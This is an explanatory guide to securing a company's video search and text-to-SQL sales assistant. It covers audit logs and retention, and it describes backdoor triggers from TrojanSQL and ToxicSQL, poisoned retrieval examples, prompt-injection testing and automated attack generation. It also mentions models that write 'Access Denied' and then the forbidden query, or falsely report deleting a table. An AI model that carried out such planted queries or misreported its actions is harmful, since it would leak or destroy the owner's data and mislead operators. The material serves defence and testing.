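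A lockout prevents more abuse the earlier it triggers. If it had triggered at the tenth search for the same plate, an officer searching once a day would have lost access after a week and a half instead of nearly two years. The first nine searches would still have succeeded, and one can be enough to find somebody. People can also ask colleagues to run searches for them. The Institute for Justice lists a deputy in Hall County, Georgia, who resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system.

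Flock Safety's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Tool Identifies Misuse Across Multiple Cases* (2026) credits Audit Assistance with investigations, dismissals and arrests, and the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, also credited it with exposing deputies' misuse. More than a third of customers had turned it on by August. Nobody knows how much misuse it misses. The ACLU notes that the arrests are consistent with a tool that catches 95% of offenders or one that catches 5%, and asks for an independent test. An auditor could have staff run a few hundred staged searches that imitate known cases, and count how many the tool flags.

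False alarms also matter because a lockout can stop legitimate work. In McDonough, Georgia, a police review cleared all 32 searches that had needed a closer look, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. The department didn't explain why those searches had stood out, so an outsider can't tell whether the flags were mistaken or the review was lenient. The distributor has only one guard on duty at night, so a lockout during a break-in would be dangerous. The distributor could suspend the guard's access to recordings but leave the live video on.

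The lockout also needs different criteria for language search, because the guard's descriptions vary. Searches without an incident number, searches outside the guard's shift, and opening many clips of the same person are better signs of misuse than repeated words.

### How long to keep footage

Deleting footage sooner is the only measure that doesn't rely on anyone being honest or attentive, because nobody can search footage that no longer exists. But some crimes are discovered late, when the relevant footage may already be gone.

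Troy, New York, has unusually detailed figures. A city councillor proposed deleting plate data after 48 hours instead of 30 days, and the police agreed to a 60-day audit of their searches. It covered 826 searches in 81 cases. WAMC's *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations* (2026) breaks down the 30 cases that, according to police, led to an arrest or investigation:

| Cases | What happened | Would 48 hours have been enough? |
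| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | Police searched within two days of the incident | Yes |
| 7 | Police heard of the incident within two days but searched later | Yes, if they had searched sooner |
| 1 | Police looked for a suspect in an old case using the previous day's footage | Yes |
| 1 | Someone reported the incident after three days | No |
| 3 | Police searched the previous 30 days | No |

Under the 48-hour rule, 19 of the 30 searches would have worked unchanged, seven would have worked if police had been quicker, and four would have lost footage. The councillor and the mayor disagree about what this means. They also disagree about whether the audit is complete, since the police gave no incident dates for the other 51 cases.

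Flock's own analysis, which Langley cites for the seven-day default, found that officers run over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week. That figure excludes full-plate searches, which may reach further back. It is a fair starting point for a video recorder searched by description, although Langley's announcement sets the new period only for plate data.

The effect also depends on what counts as evidence. The ACLU worries that Evidence Mode might preserve everything a search returns, in which case popular searches would lead it to keep large amounts of data about uninvolved people. The distributor can avoid this by keeping only the clips that a named person marks as relevant to an incident.

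Short retention protects people's past movements better than their current ones. A guard who searches for the woman in the yellow coat every day can write down each result and build a history of any length, even if the footage is deleted after seven days.

### What an audit needs

Atlanta's police published the largest recent audit in November 2026. Kiss 104 FM's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reports that the department examined 115,578 searches from that year, found 99.93% within policy and training, and is investigating the other 79. The published account does not explain how reviewers judged each search. The result is reassuring if they compared every search with its case file, but it shows little if software only checked that the reason field contained an acceptable entry, because the Haines City searches would have passed that check.

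An earlier exchange in the same city shows that searching a log for phrases can miss entries that a person reading it would find. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025) drew on logs that the outlet had obtained through a records request. When its reporters asked the police about two entries, misquoting one, the department replied that it had searched for the phrases and found nothing.

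People outside police departments have repeatedly found problems that the departments overlooked. In Pinellas County, Florida, a deputy allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. According to Institute for Justice (2026), this came to light after reporters noticed odd patterns in the audit data. A Waukesha police officer who had entered a dot as the reason for a search almost 400 times received extra training only after the Wisconsin Examiner asked about it. Austin, Texas, had some of the strictest plate-reader rules in the country, but EFF reports that the city's own audit found systematic failures to follow them.

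Independence is not enough if the reader has no time. Institute for Justice (2026) argues from its Norfolk case that understaffed auditors can't review anything effectively. Random samples help less than one might expect. If a reviewer checks 2% of searches, a single improper search has a 2% chance of coming up. For someone who has run 50 of them, the chance that at least one comes up is about

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%,

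and the reviewer then still has to recognise it as improper. Sampling therefore catches habits, but rarely a single misuse.

Logs are often incomplete as well. The Waukesha data had a column for case numbers, but it was blank. Dunwoody's had no column for reasons, and HaveIBeenFlocked could not find out whether the city had withheld the reasons or never collected them. FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago police accessed Flock camera data despite no city contract* (2026) reports that Chicago officers ran more than 23,000 searches in three months through cameras that other parties had shared. Because the city has no contract with Flock, no local rules cover those searches.

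For the distributor, a useful entry in the audit log contains:

| What to record | What a reviewer can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Who searched, when, and from which device | Compare it with the shift rota |
| The exact words, cameras and time range | See whether the search fits the incident |
| The incident number | Open the incident and ask the person who reported it |
| Clips shown, opened and exported | Spot repeated interest in one person |
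| Refused searches and emergency bypasses | Find attempts as well as successes |

Guards and their supervisor should not be able to edit the log or decide which entries the reviewer sees. The reviewer could be someone in the finance or personnel department. With 40 cameras and a few guards, there may be only a couple of hundred searches a month, which is few enough for one person to read every entry. The log also needs protection, because it records whom people were looking for.

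### Fast search or permission first

Police have good reason to want fast search, since an hour spent on paperwork can matter a great deal when a child is missing. Flock quotes an operator at the Elk Grove police in California who used to look through as many as 6,000 results for one car and now gets three. Langley writes that Flock helped to find over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026 alone. Atlanta's police chief linked plate-reader searches to 62.2% of the city's homicides that year.

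These numbers count cases in which police used the tool, not cases they solved because of it. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found that the share of crimes Atlanta's police cleared barely changed while the city's network of linked cameras grew eightfold. The cameras may still have helped, since the share might have fallen without them, and a citywide average can hide their effect on particular cases.

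EFF argues in *Too Little Too Late Flock Admits Their Technology Needs Reforms* (2026) that police should have to get a warrant before searching historic plate data. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice likewise argues that judges should decide whom police may search for, and when. Unlike every control Flock has announced, a warrant requires someone outside the police to approve the search beforehand. An officer could lie to a judge, but lying in a sworn application is riskier than choosing a false entry from a menu, and very few officers would do it 700 times.

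Warrants suit some searches better than others. A judge can weigh a request to trace one vehicle for a month, but a search for every man in a blue shirt across hundreds of cameras has no named suspect, and police often want it in the first minutes after a crime. A reasonable compromise is to allow quick searches without a warrant near the place and time of a recorded incident, and to require a warrant for following one person over days or for pattern searches that don't start from a crime.

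The US has no consistent national framework, though more than a dozen states have laws on plate readers, drones or facial recognition, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). Georgia treats misuse of plate data as a crime, and the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (GBI, 2026) announced the arrest of five former Albany officers after an internal audit. The Institute for Justice has sued Norfolk and San Jose, arguing that searching plate data without a warrant violates the Constitution. In Britain, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 and national policing standards govern police access to plate data, which forces keep for 12 months, according to The Next Web.

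A private company can't apply for a warrant, and most of these rules don't cover its guards. The distributor can still apply the same principle by requiring someone outside the security team to approve any search for a particular employee that covers more than one shift. The personnel manager might get such a request a few times a year. The guard looking for a yellow coat would then have to explain the search to a manager who knows both the guard and the employee.

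## Vetting the model and testing the interface

An attacker can mislead a working model or tamper with it before the distributor installs it. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training and set off later by a trigger, such as an unusual word. Until the trigger appears, the model writes ordinary queries.

The risk is greatest for companies that download a text-to-SQL model from a public site to avoid the cost of training one. Anyone can take a good open model, train it further on poisoned examples and upload the result under a plausible name. An attacker might also swap a trusted model file for a poisoned one during an update. The distributor can detect a swap by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it tested, but this won't detect a backdoor that was already in that file.

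### From TrojanSQL to ToxicSQL

In *TrojanSQL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) planted two kinds of backdoor in now-outdated text-to-SQL models. In one, meaningless word fragments in the question made the model add a condition that every row satisfies, so the query returned more than the user had asked for. In the other, an extra request at the end of the question made the model fetch private data, such as the list of tables. Fine-tuned models wrote the planted SQL for over 99% of triggered questions. OpenAI's Codex, which the researchers influenced only through its prompt, did so for up to 89%. On ordinary questions, the six fine-tuned models lost an average of 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

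*Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ToxicSQL, a framework with less conspicuous triggers and more damaging planted SQL. It uses triggers such as the command "sudo" at the start of a question, or two question marks or a colon at the end. The table shows how often the planted SQL appeared and ran on T5-Base, a small model fine-tuned on Spider. The last column lists protections from earlier sections that would limit the damage.

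| What the planted SQL does | Success, "sudo" | Success, two question marks | What limits the damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turns the query's conditions into a comment, so that it returns every row | 86% | 81% | Row-level security |
| Makes the database wait for almost three hours | 83% | 78% | Function allowlist, timeout |
| Deletes a table after answering | 73% | 73% | Read-only account, one statement per query |
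| Adds a condition that is always true | 71% | 68% | Row-level security |

The attack also worked on newer models. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote the planted SQL for 69% to 86% of triggered questions, depending on the trigger and the SQL. Llama Guard 3 8B, a model designed to recognise harmful content, wrote the table-deleting query for 80%. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could do this to the largest current models.

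An attacker who has no access to the sales search can still benefit from a punctuation trigger. Lin and colleagues found no double question marks in the benchmark questions, but an impatient manager could easily type them. If the planted SQL deletes a table, the attacker needs nothing more, but if it returns extra rows, the attacker must also see the answer to gain anything.

Few poisoned examples are necessary. Spider has 7,000 training examples, and these are the results on T5-Base for the SQL that comments out the conditions:

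| Poisoned share of the training data | Poisoned examples | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 61.5% | |
| 0.44% | About 31 | 56.3% | 79.4% |
| 2.20% | 154 | 57.6% | 80.6% |
| 4.47% | About 313 | 60.9% | 85.8% |
| 6.66% | About 466 | 60.9% | 76.4% |

In a further test, about 17 examples gave a 61% success rate, and about 8 gave zero. The paper's abstract highlights the 79.4%, but that model lost five points of normal accuracy, which a developer could notice by comparing it with a clean version. It is odd that fewer poisoned examples would do more harm to ordinary answers, so part of the drop may be chance variation between training runs. The 4.47% row also seems to use a different trigger from the others. With two question marks as the trigger, the figures for that share are 61.6% and 81.2%.

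### Defences against a planted backdoor

Lin and colleagues ran the poisoned queries through two SQL checkers, SQLFluff and SQLLint, and neither flagged any as malicious. This is weak evidence against query validators in general, because these tools mainly check style. For a query that would stall the database, SQLFluff reported only a line-break problem. A validator that permits only one SELECT statement and a few functions would reject the queries that stall the database or delete data. But it would accept a query whose conditions had been removed, because a query without conditions can be legitimate.

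Inspecting the questions worked poorly. A detector called ONION deletes each word in turn and checks whether the rest reads more naturally. It flagged 46% of questions with "sudo", 26% of those with two question marks and none of those with a colon. It also wrongly flagged 8% of clean questions.

Lin and colleagues also had a language model rephrase 200 questions, and the backdoors still worked. But they inserted the triggers after the rephrasing, so they did not test whether rephrasing would remove a trigger. Ordinary code that reduces repeated punctuation to a single mark would remove one of their triggers with almost no downside, though an attacker could choose a different trigger.

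Further training on clean data didn't help. The researchers trained two poisoned models on another fifth of Spider, and attack success went from 75% to 77% on one and from 80% to 78% on the other. *VisPoison* (2024), a study of models that write charts, reports that a defence based on prompting stopped ToxicSQL's attack 77% of the time, but stopped the study's own attack, which uses more natural wording, only 65% of the time.

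### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

An accuracy test compares a model's answers to ordinary questions with the correct ones, so it cannot set off the planted behaviour unless a question contains the trigger. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) explains that a model can memorise a few training examples and still do nearly as well as possible on test questions. Its experiments used complete sentences as triggers, which a tester is unlikely to type by chance.

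Searching for an unknown trigger becomes impractical as the trigger gets longer. Suppose a tester tries each of 50,000 words at the start of a question, at one second per attempt. Testing single words takes about 14 hours, but testing every pair takes 2.5 billion attempts, or about 79 years.

A more modest test is to ask 100 ordinary questions twice, the second time with a small change that should not affect the answer, such as odd punctuation or a stray word. A script then compares the syntax trees of the two generated queries. A different column order is harmless, but a missing WHERE clause should be investigated. The test catches only triggers that resemble the changes the tester tried.

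The distributor should therefore choose a model from a supplier it can identify, use a version it can keep fixed, and trust the model no more after testing than before. Zhang and colleagues recommend using official or peer-reviewed training data, getting models from reputable sources, and testing third-party services with known triggers.

### Poisoned examples without any training

Many text-to-SQL systems improve accuracy by storing questions with their correct SQL and adding the most relevant pairs to the prompt. *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the software compares embeddings of the new question and the stored ones, then gives the model up to three examples. The model tends to imitate these examples, so anyone who can write to the store can influence its queries without training it.

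Zhang and colleagues showed this on Codex. The triggers never worked without poisoned examples in the prompt. With 20 examples, 10 to 15 of them poisoned, the attack often succeeded, and Codex still answered ordinary questions better than it did with no examples. In their scenario, a dishonest service provider wrote the prompt and the customer never saw it.

An employee could do something similar at the distributor. Suppose the sales search stores a question and its query whenever a user marks the answer as helpful. A clerk could save a question about this month's sales with a query that counts cancelled orders, and managers who later asked similar questions would get inflated figures. The database and the validator would both accept the query.

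A poisoned example works only if the software retrieves it and the model imitates it. *PIDP-Attack* (2026), a study of document search, measures separately how often planted text reaches the prompt and whether the model then acts on it. The distributor can do the same by logging which examples went into each prompt. If an attack fails only because the planted example ranked fourth, a slightly different question may bring it into the top three.

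The example store needs the same controls as program code. A second person should approve each addition, the store should record who wrote it, and every stored query should pass the validator. Users can still suggest examples by marking answers as helpful, but their suggestions should wait for review.

### Testing the whole interface

A search system can be unsafe even if its model is good, so the next step is to attack the whole system. The distributor can build a copy with invented customers but the same accounts, validator and tools as the live system. It should record the prompts, the model's outputs and the steps in between, as Pedro and colleagues did.

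The test starts with a list of forbidden outcomes, each specific enough for a program to detect:

| Forbidden outcome | How the test detects it |
| --- | --- |
| A clerk learns a salary | An invented employee's salary affects the returned rows |
| Data changes | The tables differ from a copy made before the attempt |
| Customer data leaves the company | A marked customer's name reaches a dummy mailbox or web server |
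| A planted ticket falsifies an answer | The answer differs from a known correct count |
| A query overloads the server | The query runs past its time limit |

The invented employee and customer are marker records, with values that appear nowhere else. A good marker also noticeably changes totals and averages, so a leak shows up even when the query returns no individual salary. For example, the distributor's 11 employees earn $40,500 on average. If the tester adds an invented employee with a salary of $9 million, the average rises to $787,125.

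The tester then attacks through every source of text that can reach the model. For the distributor, these are the question box, customers' names and cities, support tickets, imported contacts and the example store. Trying for each of five outcomes 20 times through each of these five sources takes 500 attempts, or about 83 minutes at ten seconds each. Each attempt needs a new conversation and a restored database, since an earlier refusal or a deleted table would affect the next result. A person should also have time to read the replies and improve the attacks, as Pedro and colleagues' human testers did.

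Testers should judge whether an attack worked by what the database and tools did, not by the assistant's reply. Some small models write "Access Denied" and then the forbidden query, and in the job board's account theft the user saw a normal answer. Assistants also sometimes report that they have deleted a table when the database refused the command.

For each attempt, the tester should record whether the model wrote a forbidden query, whether the validator stopped it, and whether the database would have. If the tester records only that the attack failed, a broken validator can go unnoticed because the model never wrote a forbidden query. To check the lower layers, the tester can skip the model and send forbidden queries directly to the validator, then log in as sales_search and send them to the database. These tests are quick and give the same result every time. The tester should also ask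 a few hundred legitimate questions, because a search box that refuses everything would pass all the attack tests.

### An automated attacker

Every change to the model, prompt or tables calls for new tests, so automating them is attractive. Pedro and colleagues built an attack generator by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on 361 prompts that human testers had written to attack the job board. Only 75 of these had worked, so they also kept failed prompts that resembled successful ones, and had a language model rewrite each prompt several times. They then allowed the generator up to 40 tries at each attack on the five open-source applications.

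It succeeded in 11 of the 23 cases, or 48%. The researchers describe this as 48% of the human testers' attacks, but the humans succeeded in 22 cases, so it is exactly half of their successes. The generator did well against GPT-3.5 and poorly against GPT-4:

| | Human testers | Attack generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications using GPT-3.5 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Applications using GPT-4 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

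A developer who relied on the generator to test the GPT-4 applications would have missed vulnerabilities in 10 of the 12 cases. In their magazine article, Pedro and colleagues treat GPT-4's resistance as incidental, not as a dependable protection. The generator is useful for checking that old attacks still fail after an update, but it can't replace a skilled tester. Either a developer or an attacker could build a stronger generator with a current model and more examples.

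### What the "70% security enhancement" measures

*Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems* (Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada, Cambridge University Press, 2025) offers SQLShield, a dataset for training attack detectors. It contains over 10,500 pairs of questions and SQL queries, about half of them malicious. Around 3,000 of the malicious questions contain a piece of SQL in place of a value such as a city. The rest are SQL commands typed as questions, plain requests for harmful actions, and attempts to get around rules in the prompt.

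The researchers trained one small model to classify questions and another to classify generated queries. Both were over 99% accurate on the dataset's test portion and took about a hundredth of a second per check. Unlike LLM Guard, neither model inspects the rows the database returns. The dataset also contains no planted support tickets.

The paper's abstract claims a "70% security enhancement" for a system that uses both detectors, without explaining the calculation. The figure is probably the drop in harmful SQL in a test with 200 malicious questions. GPT-3.5 alone wrote harmful SQL for 139 of them (69.5%). With the detectors in place, none of the questions reached the text-to-SQL model, so the rate fell to zero.

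That figure depends heavily on the model used for comparison. GPT-4 wrote harmful SQL for 58.5% of the same questions, and Code Llama for 43.5%, so the "enhancement" would have been smaller with either. The test also counted harmful queries without running them on a protected database, which would have refused many of them if the account had narrow permissions. Most importantly, the 200 questions came from SQLShield itself, and the researchers don't state that they kept them out of the detectors' training data. The result is therefore not evidence that the detectors would stop 70%, or any other share, of real attacks.

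A test with a backdoored model is more informative. Chafik and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on poisoned data and asked it 300 questions containing a trigger. The question detector caught only 16, because the questions looked harmless. The query detector flagged all 300 resulting SQL queries. This supports checking the SQL even when the question looks harmless.

However, the complete system rejected only 290, although the query detector should have caught every one. The paper doesn't explain the other ten. One possible cause is that the system relies on a language model, prompted with instructions, to call the detectors in the right order. Ordinary code should call them instead, so that no query can run without a check.

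### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the distributor makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

A true success rate of about 1% is therefore still possible. For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

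| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

An attacker using a script can easily make 10,000 attempts, and 100 successes would be more than enough to copy the customer list. The distributor would need about 30,000 test attempts without a single success to lower the bound on the attack's success rate to one in 10,000.

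Even that bound can be too optimistic, because test prompts are often variations on a few ideas. If the 300 attempts consist of 10 ideas in 30 wordings each, and the wordings of each idea tend to succeed or fail together, they may provide little more evidence than 10 independent attempts. The bound would then be about 26%.

The calculation does not hold against an adaptive attacker. The 1% is an average over the kinds of attack the tester chose, but an attacker can choose others, learn from each failure and keep using whatever works. On the job board, a blunt request to ignore the ban on changes failed, but a longer one worked every time. Repeating the blunt request 300 times might have produced a clean test, but that result would have put no limit on the longer request's success rate.

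The bound is more useful for mistakes in ordinary use, provided the test questions resemble those that employees ask. For deliberate attacks, the distributor should rely more on the direct tests of the database account, because their results don't depend on how a question is worded. Software can repeat those tests every night in case somebody has changed the account's rights.

### Logging each query

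Tests can't cover every attack, so the distributor also needs to notice attacks on the live system. The database's own log isn't enough, because it attributes every query to sales_search. The application should write one entry for each generated query, including refused ones:

| What to record | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Request number and time | 48213, 2 December 2026, 14:07 |
| Asker, from the login system | okafor, warehouse clerk |
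| Question | What does everyone at the north site earn? |
| Generated query | A SELECT on names and salaries |
| Tables touched | staff |
| Outcome and rows returned | Refused by the validator, 0 rows |

If an agent runs five queries for one question, all five log entries should have the same request number. The validator can supply the table names, since it has already parsed the query. Each entry should also identify the model version and any stored examples or tickets in the prompt, so that an investigator can trace planted text to its source.

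The log should contain the number of rows each query returned but not their contents, or it will become a second copy of the database. Questions and queries can still include personal details, so the log needs restricted access and a deletion date. As with the recorder's audit log, the people who use the search should not be able to edit the search log. The log also contains text that attackers wrote, so a language model that summarises it for the administrator should have no tools.

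PostgreSQL can keep a separate record of what it received:

```sql
ALTER ROLE sales_search SET log_statement = 'all';
```

An administrator has to run this command, and the account can't switch the setting off. After the validator approves a query, the application can add the request number to it as a comment, which makes the two logs easy to match.

### Which patterns deserve an alert

An alert is useful only if somebody has time to investigate it. With 400 questions a day, a rule that wrongly flags 5% of them produces 20 false alarms daily, and the administrator will soon ignore them. These patterns are more specific:

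| Pattern | What it may mean |
| --- | --- |
| A query in the database log has no matching application entry | Somebody is using the account's password directly |
| One person causes several refusals involving forbidden tables within an hour | A direct attack in progress |
| An agent reads tickets, then queries a table the question didn't concern | Planted text is influencing the agent |
| A query returns far more rows than similar questions usually do | Bulk copying, or a backdoor that removed the conditions |
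| A result includes a marker customer | Somebody is copying the customer list |

The first pattern should alert the administrator immediately, because it has few innocent explanations. The others need context. If a manager asks why Harrow Pumps ordered less, an agent has good reason to read tickets and then orders, so that sequence alone should not block the request. A marker customer in the live database should have no orders, so that it doesn't distort sales figures.

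### Revoking access quickly

The response should match the problem. If one clerk seems to be probing for salaries, the administrator can block that login in the search application and leave everyone else's access alone. If planted text or a faulty model may be affecting all users, the administrator needs to shut off the database account:

```sql
ALTER ROLE sales_search NOLOGIN;

SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
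FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'sales_search';
```

The first command prevents new connections but leaves existing ones open. Since applications keep a pool of open connections, the search box could keep running queries for hours. The second command closes those connections. If the commands were run in the opposite order, the application could reconnect between them. If the search uses a read replica, the administrator runs the first command on the main database, waits for the change to reach the replica, and then runs the second command on the replica.

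Shutting off the database account doesn't stop an agent from emailing data it has already read, so the administrator should also stop the agent and revoke its tokens for email and other services. Someone should practise the whole procedure on the test copy and time it, since an agent can send a customer list in seconds.

The administrator should save the logs before cleaning up, then remove the planted ticket or example and any cached copies. To find out what an attacker saw, an investigator can rerun the logged queries on a backup from the day they were first run. Before the search goes back into service, the tester should add the attack to the test set and check that the system stops it and several reworded versions.
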